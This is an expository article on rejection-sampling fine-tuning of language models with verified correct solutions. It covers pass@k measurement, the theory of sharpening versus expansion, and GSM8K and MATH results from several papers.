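# Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on correct solutions: what it can add to a base model and what it cannot

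## What the method is and how its results are measured

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is a method for training language models on problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. A model writes many solutions to each problem, a program discards those that end in a wrong answer, and a model is then trained to imitate the rest. In principle, the method requires only problems with known final answers, not worked solutions written by hand. It reliably raises the share of problems that a model answers correctly on the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also enables the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measure.

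### How a model assigns probabilities to solutions

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the problem and on everything written so far. The computer draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole solution y to a problem x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

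p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T−1)

The probability of a particular solution is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the solution gets longer. If each of a solution's 200 tokens has a probability of 98%, the model writes that exact text in fewer than 2% of its attempts. At 99% per token, the share is about 13%. The chance of solving the problem is higher than either figure because it is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that reach the right answer, and most problems have many such texts.

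A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so it writes the same solution every time. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more probable, so repeated attempts begin to differ.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. It adjusts the model's parameters to make each token in these texts more probable given the ones before it. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a change that makes one solution more likely also shifts the probabilities on problems outside the training set. Any improvement on unseen test problems must come from these shifts.

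### One round, step by step

The name comes from Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, who worked with Meta's LLaMA models and a collection of school word problems. Their round went like this:

1. They took the training problems, each with a known answer and a human-written solution, and fine-tuned the model on the human solutions so that it would reason in steps without examples in the prompt.
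2. They had this model write k solutions to each problem at temperature 0.7, with k as high as 100.
3. They discarded every solution with a wrong final answer, and every solution containing a calculation that Python evaluated differently.
4. They removed near-duplicates, keeping one solution for each distinct list of equations. Order mattered here: 3+4=7 and 4+3=7 counted as different.
5. They added the survivors to the human-written solutions and trained on the whole set by ordinary next-token prediction. This training started from the original pre-trained model, not from the one that had done the sampling.

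One can then sample from the new model and go round again. Yuan and colleagues stopped after a single round.

Removing duplicates discards most of the correct solutions. Out of 100 samples per problem, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced an average of 53 correct solutions, but only about 5 were distinct. The 33-billion-parameter model produced 89 correct solutions but fewer than 3 distinct ones, so a model that is correct more often does not necessarily produce more varied training data. Yuan and colleagues attribute the low number of distinct solutions to overfitting on the training problems.

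### Names and lineage

The idea behind RFT appeared earlier in expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A slow tree search finds strong moves, a fast neural network learns to imitate them, and the improved network guides the next search. Polu, Han and colleagues (February 2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, ran such a loop with a language model that wrote formal proofs. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (March 2022), in *STaR*, did the same for reasoning in ordinary language, generating one temperature-zero solution per problem and, if it failed, trying again with the answer as a hint. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (April 2023), in *RAFT*, kept the best of K responses as scored by a learned model of human preferences. RFT and ReST both appeared in August 2023.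 Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, tested ReST on machine translation with a quality threshold that rose from step to step. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (December 2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, simplified ReST into ReST^EM, which uses a right-or-wrong check, and noted that RFT amounts to one round of it. All these language-model methods are one procedure with small variations in the number of samples, the scoring, and whether each round restarts from the base model (STaR, ReST^EM) or continues from the last one (RAFT, ReST). *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) likewise treats STaR, ReST^EM and RFT as a single approach.

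### What the filter lets through

A verifier decides whether a solution is correct. For formal proofs, it is a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts only valid steps; for programs, it is a set of tests. For most mathematics problems, the verifier compares the final answer with the known one. This takes little compute, but it accepts some solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, as Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) warned in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. RFT with an answer check trains on those solutions too. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that showing the model the answer as a hint, as STaR does, led to many more solutions of this kind.

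Singh and colleagues write the training objective as the average of r(x, y) × log p(y | x), where r is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong solution therefore contributes nothing, and a problem on which every attempt fails drops out of training. This limited Zelikman and colleagues' loop, which stopped improving once the model stopped solving new training problems, so they added the hints.

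When every problem gets the same number of attempts, easy problems yield far more correct solutions, so hard problems are underrepresented in the training set even when some of their solutions are correct. To limit this imbalance, Singh and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and kept at most 10 correct ones per problem. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that MetaMathQA, a popular collection of solutions by the OpenAI model GPT-3.5, had no new solution for 51.1% of the hardest MATH training problems.

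As MetaMathQA also illustrates, the name RFT covers two methods that differ in which model generates the solutions. In own-sample RFT, the model being trained generates them itself, while in teacher-sample RFT they come from another, usually stronger model. Teacher-sample RFT is therefore a form of distillation, the training of one model on another's output. Yuan and colleagues did both, since they also pooled solutions from several LLaMA models. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude*, define RFT as sampling from a teacher such as GPT-4. The training step is the same in both methods, but a teacher can supply solutions that the student would almost never generate, so a result for one method may not hold for the other.

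### Benchmarks and pass@k

Three collections of problems recur in this literature:

- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic.
- MATH, which *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced, has 12,500 problems from high school competitions, graded from 1 to 5 in difficulty.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest for strong high school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

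The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt solves a problem, averaged over all the problems in the test. Many papers instead score one solution generated at temperature zero. More generally, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it can be much higher than pass@1. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported that OpenAI's programming model Codex solved 28.8% of the test problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

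The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples and see whether one is right, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n, counted the c correct ones, and worked out what share of all possible selections of k samples would contain at least one success. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k samples out of n, and C(n−c, k) of them contain only failures. Hence, for each problem:

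pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose that 2 of 100 samples are correct and k is 10. A random selection of ten misses both correct samples if they are among the 90 left out, which has a probability of 90/100 × 89/99, or about 81%. So pass@10 is about 19%, although pass@1 is only 2%. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.02)^10, gives 18.3%. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average, because chance errors in the estimated success rate do not cancel out after the power is taken. Their formula, which gives the 19%, remains the standard one, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents it. It needs n to be comfortably larger than k, because when the two are equal it can only return 0 or 1 for each problem, which makes the estimate noisy again.

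Scores also depend on sampling temperature. Chen and colleagues found that one mid-sized model scored best on pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and on pass@100 at 0.8, since more varied samples help when only one has to be correct. Comparing two models at one fixed temperature may therefore favor one of them.

Pass@k shows which problems a model can solve at all, but it reflects little of everyday use, where someone would still have to pick the right solution out of the k. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, with values of k in the hundreds, and they name two hazards. The first is lucky guessing, which becomes serious as k grows. On AIME, someone guessing whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would have a 63% chance of hitting the answer at least once in 1,000 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read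 some of the solutions by hand, and they put more trust in programming problems, where guesses almost never pass all the tests. The second hazard is that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution if k were astronomically large, so pass@k is meaningful only when k is small enough to be practical.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Yue and colleagues studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a close relative of RFT, and much of the evidence that bears on RFT comes from work on RLVR. In both methods, a model samples solutions and a verifier marks each one 1 or 0. Training then makes the correct solutions more probable. Most versions of RLVR also make the failed ones less probable, whereas RFT ignores them. RLVR keeps sampling from the model as it changes, while RFT draws a whole batch from a fixed model before training starts.

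The most common RLVR algorithm in these comparisons is GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It scores each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same problem. In the version given in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), an attempt's weight in training is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 2 attempts out of 8 succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 8 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. So although GRPO uses failed attempts, it is like RFT in that the model learns nothing from problems it never solves.

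### Sharpening and expansion

Suppose a base model attempts each of 100 problems 1,000 times. It succeeds on half its attempts at each of 60 problems and fails every attempt at the other 40. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@1000 is 60%. After fine-tuning, its pass@1 is 50%.

That rise could have come about in two ways. One is sharpening, where solutions that the base model already produced sometimes become more frequent. For example, the model might now succeed in five out of six attempts on the same 60 problems and still fail on the rest, which would leave pass@1000 at 60%. The other is expansion, where the model solves problems that the base model did not solve within a stated, large number of attempts. For example, its success rate on the 60 problems might be unchanged, but it might now always solve 20 of the other 40, which would raise pass@1000 to 80%. Pass@1 is the same in both cases,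 so it cannot distinguish them on its own.

Pure sharpening cannot raise pass@1 above the share of problems that the base model solves at least occasionally, which pass@k at a large k estimates. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not fully close the gap between pass@1 and pass@k. The two scores can also move in opposite directions. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model for 100 passes over human-written solutions, single-attempt accuracy kept rising slowly, while the share of problems solved within 100 attempts peaked in the first few passes and then fell.

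The word "stated" matters in the definition of expansion because a run of failures never proves that success was impossible. A model that fails a problem 1,000 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Correct solutions to that problem are outside the model's effective support (the outputs that turn up within the given number of samples), but they may still be inside its support (the outputs with any probability above zero). Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from one in 5,000 attempts to one in five. Researchers who sampled the base model 1,000 times will most likely count this as expansion, while those who sampled it 50,000 times will almost certainly count it as sharpening.

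## What the mathematics allows when a model learns from its own correct answers

A round of own-sample RFT trains on a sample of the base model's outputs with the failures removed. If that sample were infinitely large and the model fit it perfectly, a short calculation would give the outcome. Real rounds fall well short of this ideal, but most arguments about what the method can add start from it.

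### The ideal round

Let q(y | x) be the probability that the base model gives to solution y of problem x. The model's pass rate p on that problem is the sum of q(y | x) over all correct solutions. Fine-tuning minimises the average of −log π(y | x) over the training set, where π stands for the model in training. By a standard result in information theory, this average is smallest when π equals the distribution that produced the training examples. That distribution is q without the wrong solutions, so the best possible π is:

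π(y | x) = q(y | x) / p if y is correct, and 0 if y is wrong

Dividing by p makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) states the result in this form, and *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula differently. The new distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model (the average log ratio of new to old probabilities) of any distribution that contains only correct solutions. That divergence is exactly −log p, so an ideal round changes the model most on the problems it is least likely to solve.

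Suppose a base model solves a problem by path A in 10% of its attempts and by path B in 1%, and the other 89% are wrong. Its pass rate is 0.11. After an ideal round, A has a probability of 0.10 / 0.11, or about 0.91, and B has 0.01 / 0.11, or about 0.09. The model now solves the problem every time. B is about nine times as common as it was, but A is still ten times as common as B, and any path that had probability zero still does.

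Wu and colleagues prove that an ideal round of training cannot lower pass@k at any k, because it multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor. Such a round is pure sharpening and leaves the relative probabilities of the correct solutions unchanged.

Liu and colleagues point out that the formula predicts too much improvement. Under the formula, a base model that solved a problem once in a million attempts would solve it every time after a single round, and a second round would add nothing. Real gains are smaller and level off after a few rounds. The formula leaves out that the number of samples is finite and that all problems share the same parameters.

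### What 64 samples contain

If the model with paths A and B makes 64 attempts, it takes A about six times on average and B less than once. The chance that B never appears is 0.99^64, or about 53%, and then the training set contains only A and training pushes the model towards A alone. Over many runs B would still make up 9% of the correct samples, but a single run usually has either no B or about one B in seven. A model trained only on A will probably take B even less often in the next round. This is one way the losses of variety measured in experiments can arise.

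Removing duplicates raises B's average share of the training set from 9% to about 24%. If the set keeps one copy of each distinct solution, as in Yuan and colleagues' recipe, A and B get equal weight whenever both appear. Deduplication therefore partly flattens the base model's distribution over correct solutions, but it can't add a solution that was never sampled.

On hard problems, the more serious risk is that the samples contain no correct solution at all. With a pass rate of 0.02, the probability of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98^64, or 73%. With a pass rate of 0.0001, it is 0.6%. A 95% chance of at least one success requires about 150 attempts in the first case and about 30,000 in the second, or roughly 3/p for a pass rate of p. A problem without a success drops out of training, so with 64 attempts the predicted rise from 0.0001 to 1 almost never begins.

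### The gradient of log p

The ideal formula describes where training ends if everything goes perfectly. A second calculation describes the direction in which it sets out. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters increases a quantity fastest. At the start of training, π equals q, and the pass rate p is the sum of π(y | x) over the correct solutions. Since ∇π = π ∇log π,

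∇log p = ∇p / p = (1/p) × Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x), summed over correct y

The right-hand side is the average of ∇log π(y | x) over the model's correct solutions, which is the step that fine-tuning takes on them. Davis and Recht (2025) derive this identity in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* and conclude that training on accepted samples is gradient ascent on the logarithm of the pass rate. That makes RFT a policy-gradient method, one that samples from a model and adjusts its parameters to raise the expected reward. REINFORCE, the simplest such method, weights each sample's ∇log π by its reward. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, failures contribute nothing to the update, so RFT is a policy-gradient method that doesn't penalize failures.

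Davis and Recht show that the average step depends only on the difference between the weight on successes and the weight on failures, so the missing penalty matters less than one might expect. Because probabilities add up to 1, the average of ∇log π over all of a model's samples, right and wrong, is zero. Adding the same number to every weight therefore does not change the average step. For example, weights of +1 and 0 give the same average step as weights of +0.5 and −0.5. When GRPO gives +1.7 to each of 2 successes and −0.6 to each of 6 failures, only the gap of 2.3 affects the average step. A penalty can still make the steps less noisy.

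This equivalence is why theory about RLVR often carries over to RFT, but it holds only for the first step on each batch of samples. After that, the model being trained is no longer the one that wrote the samples, and a different guarantee applies. The average log-probability that the model being trained assigns to the base model's correct solutions, plus a constant, never exceeds log p, and the two are equal at the start. So if training raises this average, the pass rate must end up higher than it began, at least across the training problems as a group and with enough samples. Expectation-maximization, the "EM" in ReST^EM, uses the same reasoning. Neither argument applies exactly to recipes that sample from one model and then train another, such as Yuan and colleagues' restart from the pre-trained model.

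When training covers several problems, the result also depends on how they are weighted. The gradient of log p is ∇p divided by p, so maximizing log p gives a problem with a pass rate of 0.02 a weight of 50, compared with 1 when maximizing p. RFT weights problems this way only if it averages over the correct solutions to each problem before combining problems. If it pools all correct solutions, each problem contributes solutions in proportion to p, which cancels the 1/p weight, and training maximizes the unweighted average pass rate. Singh and colleagues' objective pools solutions, but their cap of 10 per problem moves it part of the way towards log p.

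The number of samples also limits the weighting. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that averaging over the successes among N samples gives, in expectation, a weighted sum of the gradients of pass@1 through pass@N, where the gradient of pass@k has weight 1/k. The sum equals the gradient of log p only with unlimited samples. With N samples, it equals ∇p times (1 − (1 − p)^N) / p, so the weight on ∇p is never more than N. The table gives this weight for three pass rates.

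| What the average step climbs | p = 0.5 | p = 0.02 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (all correct solutions pooled) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO's objective, with very large groups | 2 | 7 | 100 |
| log p, unlimited samples | 2 | 50 | 10,000 |
| log p, cut off at 64 samples | 2 | 36 | 64 |

In practice, then, hard problems rarely receive this strong emphasis. At a pass rate of 0.0001, the weight of 64 is an average over many runs, and the problem contributes nothing in more than 99% of them. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one of these objectives over the others. All of them rise with the pass rate p, and a sufficiently flexible model would maximise them all by always answering correctly.

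### The support argument

Davis and Recht write that fine-tuning on correct answers cannot make progress if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce them, and that "no sophisticated implementation of policy gradient can circumvent this constraint." An earlier version of *The Invisible Leash* stated this idea as a theorem about RLVR, that every correct solution with nonzero probability after training also had nonzero probability before. The reasoning is that a model never samples a solution of probability zero, so the solution never earns a reward and no update favors it. A corollary was that the trained model's pass@k cannot exceed the base model's as k grows without limit. The same reasoning would apply to own-sample RFT.

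The theorem excludes almost nothing, because language models never assign a probability of zero. A model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. An exponential is always positive, so every token has a positive probability, and so does every finite string of tokens. The support of the base model therefore includes every correct solution to every problem. Even a model that picked tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 would write a given 200-token proof with a probability of about 10^−901. True zeros come from constraints outside the model, such as a length limit or a sampling rule that discards the least likely tokens.

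Wu and colleagues have since dropped the theorem. The current version proves the facts about ideal reweighting given above and replaces support with a threshold, so that a problem counts as accessible if the model's pass rate on it exceeds some small number ε. This applies effective support to whole problems. The earlier version applied a threshold to individual texts, which is awkward for long solutions. If each token in a 200-token text has a probability of 95%, the whole text has a probability of only 0.0035%, although the model may well solve the problem in most attempts by writing one of many similar texts.

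If the support argument uses a threshold ε instead of zero, ideal reweighting can lift a problem from below ε to above it, because it multiplies the probability of every correct solution. Wu and colleagues state this explicitly. The formula allows a model to go from one success in 5,000 attempts to one in five, but the model must first sample a correct solution, which takes 1/p attempts on average. The support argument therefore becomes a claim about the number of attempts needed, and how much it rules out depends on the sampling budget.

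Training can also use more attempts per problem than the test used to evaluate it. A test with 1,000 attempts will probably miss a problem that the base model solves once in 5,000. A hundred rounds of expert iteration, with 64 attempts per round, give 6,400 attempts and a 72% chance of at least one success, even if the model doesn't improve between rounds. If the model then learns the solution, the test results will show expansion.

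### Problems that share parameters

So far we have treated each problem as having its own probability distribution, independent of the others. A real model uses the same parameters for all problems, so training on one can raise or lower the pass rate on another. The two earlier results therefore no longer hold. Pass@k can fall, and the pass rate can change even on a problem with no correct sample.

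Suppose a model does one kind of step, such as an addition with a carry, correctly 60% of the time, and its errors are independent. It solves 36% of easy problems, which need two such steps, but only about one in 27,000 hard problems, which need twenty (0.6^20 ≈ 0.00004). With 64 attempts per problem, the hard problems add almost nothing to the training set. But if training on the easy problems makes each step 95% reliable, and the same parameters carry out the step in both kinds of problem, the pass rate on the hard problems rises to 0.95^20, or 36%. Someone testing the model with 1,000 attempts per problem would almost certainly conclude that training had expanded the set of problems it can solve, although at the level of single steps, training sharpened something the model already did more often than not.

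The example assumes that the improved step carries over in full. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) examines what shared parameters can guarantee without that assumption. It analyzes a simplified language model in which a single set of weights, shared across all problems, turns fixed features of the problem and the text so far into token probabilities. Every problem has exactly one correct answer, N tokens long, from a vocabulary of k tokens. The paper also assumes that some setting of the weights would prefer the correct token at every step by a margin γ. As in RFT, only correct samples change the weights.

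Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that on problems where the base model gives the correct answer a probability of at least α, training can raise that probability to 1 − ε, and the number of answers to check grows only in proportion to (1/α + 1/ε) / γ². Bringing the error over all problems below ε, however, takes a number of checks that depends on the base model's likelihood quantile, which is roughly the success probability that the model exceeds on all but a fraction ε of problems. If a base model succeeds half the time on 60% of problems and practically never on the rest, the quantile is one half for any target error above 40% and practically zero for any target below it. The number of checks grows as one over the quantile, up to a maximum of about k^N, the number needed for blind guessing, where k is the vocabulary size and N is the answer length in tokens. For answers of 100 tokens from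 a vocabulary of two, that maximum is about 10^30.

They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case if it learns only whether the whole answer is right. This means that some collections of problems and features are this hard. Others may be easier, like the additions above, where success on easy problems carries over to hard ones. Real problems also have many acceptable solution texts, while the theory allows only one. The worst case is so hard because the algorithm gets feedback only on the whole answer. If a verifier could check the answer after every token, the worst-case number would grow with N × k instead of k^N, which is 200 instead of 10^30 in the example.

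### Coverage and the cost of sharpening

The idea that the base model's success probabilities determine the resources training needs goes back to *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024), which gave sharpening a formal theory. Unlike RFT, this setting has no verifier, and a response's score is its log-probability under the base model. In the version closest to RFT, the base model writes N responses to each of n prompts, and the model being trained imitates the most probable response to each prompt.

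Temperature-zero sampling, which picks the most probable token at each step, doesn't always find a model's most probable response. Suppose one first token has a probability of 60% and leads to ten equally likely continuations, while another has 40% and leads to only one. Temperature-zero sampling takes the 60% token and ends with a response of probability 6%, although a response of probability 40% was available. Huang and colleagues prove that temperature-zero sampling will find a response once its probability is above one half, so sharpening the model past that point removes the need to search for it.

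Their measure of difficulty is the coverage coefficient:

C = average over prompts of 1 / q(y* | x), where y* is the most probable response

Each term is the expected number of samples before y* first appears. They prove that, for some classes of models, any method that only samples from the base model and reads off probabilities needs at least on the order of C × log M / ε² samples, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, where M is the number of candidate models that training chooses among and ε is the share of prompts on which the result may fail. Imitating the best of N responces comes close to this bound, so no other method of this kind does much better in the worst case. The bound applies to a fixed base model and a fixed number of responses per prompt. Varying the number from prompt to prompt improves the dependence on ε, and reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely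 responses can avoid the dependence on C if the class of models has a suitable structure.

Without a verifier, sharpening makes a model more confident, but it improves accuracy only where confidence correlates with correctness. Huang and colleagues find that it often does. For Microsoft's small model Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH, correct solutions had noticeably higher probabilities than wrong ones. But suppose a wrong response has a probability of 30% and the only correct one has 20%. Sharpening by the model's own likelihood ends with the wrong response, while an ideal round of RFT ends with the correct one, because the verifier adds information the model didn't have about which responses are right.

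For RFT one therefore has to replace the most probable response with the set of correct ones. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do this for training with an outside reward in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, where C becomes the average of 1/p over problems and p is the model's pass rate on a problem. If one draws N samples per problem, the chance that a verifier finds no correct one is at most C/N. The average is very sensitive to hard problems. If a model has a pass rate of 0.5 on 99 problems and 0.0001 on one, C is about 102, compared with 2 without the last problem. A single problem with a pass rate of zero would make C infinite. The likelihood quantile avoids this by leaving out the fraction ε of problems with the lowest pass rates, which suits the practical question of how many problems one can solve with an acceptable number of samples.

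Huang, Jiang and colleagues also show that good coverage at the start may not last. They construct a case where C is at most 6 for the base model, yet REINFORCE makes the best response exponentially unlikely before it recovers, even though the expected reward rises throughout. The construction needs intermediate rewards, which let training settle for a while on a response that is good but not the best. This cannot happen in the same form when a verifier marks each solution right or wrong, because the expected reward on a single problem is then the pass rate. With right-or-wrong checks, the risk comes from finite samples and from problems that interfere with each other through shared parameters.

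### When easy problems lead to hard ones

A lower bound for sampling from a fixed base model doesn't cover expert iteration, where each round samples from an improved model. Liu and colleagues analyse that loop with a right-or-wrong verifier and a finite number of problems per round. In each round the model attempts n problems, once each in the simplest version, and the next model is the best fit to the solutions that pass. Their first result is a lower bound on the new average pass rate V′ in terms of the old one, V. Leaving out a small correction, it reads:

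V′ ≥ 1 − γ − K / √V

K shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so more problems give a better guarantee. A larger V does too, because a better model produces more correct solutions to train on, and this feedback loop keeps the improvement going. For example, with γ = 0.05 and K = 0.1, a starting pass rate of 30% gives a guaranteed level of 77% after one round and 84% after two, where it stays. From 1%, the right-hand side is negative and guarantees nothing, and from 90%, it is lower than the starting point. The theory therefore guarantees steady progress only on problems of medium difficulty. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern on a synthetic task of finding shortest paths in graphs, where accuracy declined over the rounds when the task was very easy for the model and became unstable or collapsed when it was very hard.

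The term γ comes from Liu and colleagues' assumption that, on all but a fraction γ of problems, the model's pass rate is at least some fixed fraction of its average. In other words, few problems are much harder for the model than the rest. If a base model never solves 40 out of 100 problems, γ must be at least 0.4, so the guarantee cannot exceed 60%, the same ceiling as for pure sharpening. This matters to the dispute about expansion because the theory explains how a model gets better at problems it sometimes solves but does not cover problems it never solves.

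Their second result compares two schedules for the same number of rounds. The easy-to-hard curriculum trains on the easiest level in the first round, the next level in the second, and so on. The baseline trains on an equal mixture of all levels in every round. The central assumption is that the ratio of pass rates between neighboring levels stays within fixed limits for every model that training might reach. For example, if the pass rate on the second level is always at least three quarters of that on the first, a model that reaches 90% on the first must reach at least 67.5% on the second. The theorem therefore assumes transfer from easy to hard problems and does not prove it.

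Under this assumption, Liu and colleagues prove that the curriculum has the better guarantee when three conditions hold:

- The gaps between levels are moderate. With tiny gaps the order makes hardly any difference, and with very large ones the improved model still produces too few correct solutions at the next level.
- There are enough problems per round. Near a critical number, the range of starting pass rates for which the curriculum has an advantage shrinks abruptly.
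- The starting pass rate is high enough for the first rounds to get going, but not so high that the guarantee is already at its limit.

Predictable ratios between levels also help. However, the comparison is between two lower bounds, and the schedule with the higher bound may not produce the better model. The experiments on arithmetic and algebra mostly agree with the prediction about moderate gaps.

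The additions with a carry show why the size of the gaps matters. At 60% reliability per step, the model solves two-step problems about 10,000 times as often as twenty-step problems, so a next round that jumped straight from one to the other would find almost no correct solutions. Intermediate levels can avoid this. The model already solves 13% of four-step problems. If training on those raises the reliability to 80%, it will solve 17% of eight-step problems, and if training on these raises it to 90%, it will solve 12% of twenty-step problems. At each of these levels, 64 attempts at a problem almost always include a correct solution. The scheme fails if the reliability stops rising, or if the longer problems need a step that the shorter ones don't contain.

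## Accuracy gains on math benchmarks from a model's own correct solutions

In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues included addition in the first experiments with this kind of loop on a language model's own reasoning. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums with only worked examples in its prompt. They then trained it in rounds on its own correct solutions. Without hints, GPT-J improved in the stages one would expect from the theory, generally doing badly on sums of n digits until it had become good at sums of n − 1 digits.

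On GSM8K word problems, the same loop raised GPT-J's accuracy from 3.1% to 10.1% over 36 rounds. Fine-tuning GPT-J to answer without reasoning reached 5.8%. The loop used only a quarter of the training problems because the model never solved the others. Adding hints raised accuracy only to 10.7%. The gain was larger on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, where accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.8% without hints. The loop needs a model that already has some ability. The older and smaller GPT-2 failed to improve even on addition.

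### A hundred samples per problem

In August 2023, Yuan and colleagues tested RFT against a stronger baseline, a model fine-tuned on human-written solutions. LLaMA-7B solved 11.0% of the GSM8K test problems with eight worked examples in its prompt, and 35.9% after fine-tuning on the human-written solutions. Adding the model's own correct solutions, drawn from 100 samples per training problem, raised accuracy to 41.7%. RFT therefore added about 6 points to the 25 gained from the human-written solutions. The table gives their results for five models.

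| Model | Accuracy after human solutions only (%) | Accuracy after RFT (%) | Correct samples per problem, out of 100 | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 41.6 | 47.5 | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The test set has 1,319 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The four smaller models gained 5 to 6 points, well above that error. The 33B model's loss of 0.1 points amounts to one or two problems.

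Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the figures in the last column. They argue that new solution paths help and that the 33B model produced few of them. Their other results fit this explanation. Keeping all the duplicates made the training set many times larger but made little difference to accuracy. Taking more samples helped, with diminishing returns. Three samples per problem gave a gain of about 2 points, while going from 50 samples to 100 added only about one distinct solution per problem.

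Another explanation fits the table about as well. The 33B model had already trained on human solutions to these same problems, and it got them right in 89% of its attempts, compared with 55% on the test. The filter therefore removed little, and most of the remaining solutions were close to what the model already wrote. A direct test would be to train on more varied samples from the 33B model. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 increased the number of distinct solutions from 2.78 to 4.77, but Yuan and colleagues did not search for the best setting because sampling took too long.

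Training on solutions pooled from four models of up to 13 billion parameters, with 12.84 distinct solutions per problem, took LLaMA-7B to 49.3%. When the pool also included the 33B model's solutions, the 33B model reached 57.9%. It could therefore still learn from the training problems, which supports the explanation by variety. The 33B model had contributed little to this pool: only 6.5% of the distinct solutions came from it alone, against around 15% for each of the others. However, LLaMA-7B's own samples account for only 5.8 points of its total gain of 13.4. The rest came with other models' solutions and four times as many samples. Even the pooled solutions did not improve the 65B model.

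### Several rounds on competition problems

In December 2023, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 models on only the models' own solutions to the harder problems of MATH. The larger model, PaLM 2-L, solved 41.0% of the test problems after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many samples per problem reached 40.3%. Further rounds therefore seem to help slightly more than drawing more samples from the base model, as would be expected if the improved model finds solutions that the base model missed. However, the margin is small, and results vary between runs. In another experiment, training on 4,000 problems gave slightly lower accuracy than training on 2,000. Singh and colleagues attributed this to variation between runs, which were too expensive to repeat.

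Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first round, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising steadily. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the second round lowered test accuracy. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since they had only 2,342 training problems for APPS, compared with 7,500 for MATH. A verifier does not prevent overfitting, because memorized solutions also pass its check.

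In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the larger model gained more, contrary to what Yuan and colleagues had seen. On MATH, PaLM 2-L gained 6.34 points and the smaller PaLM 2-S gained 5.94. One likely reason is that MATH is difficult, which left the larger model more to learn. The experimental design may also have contributed, because Yuan and colleagues sampled from models that had just trained on human solutions to the same problems, whereas Singh and colleagues took their first samples from a model that had not.

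Singh and colleagues also found that a model did better when trained on its own solutions than on human ones. They compared the two on the same set of about 5,000 problems, with one solution per problem in each case. They suggest that model-written solutions are closer to what the model would write anyway, so training has to change the model less.

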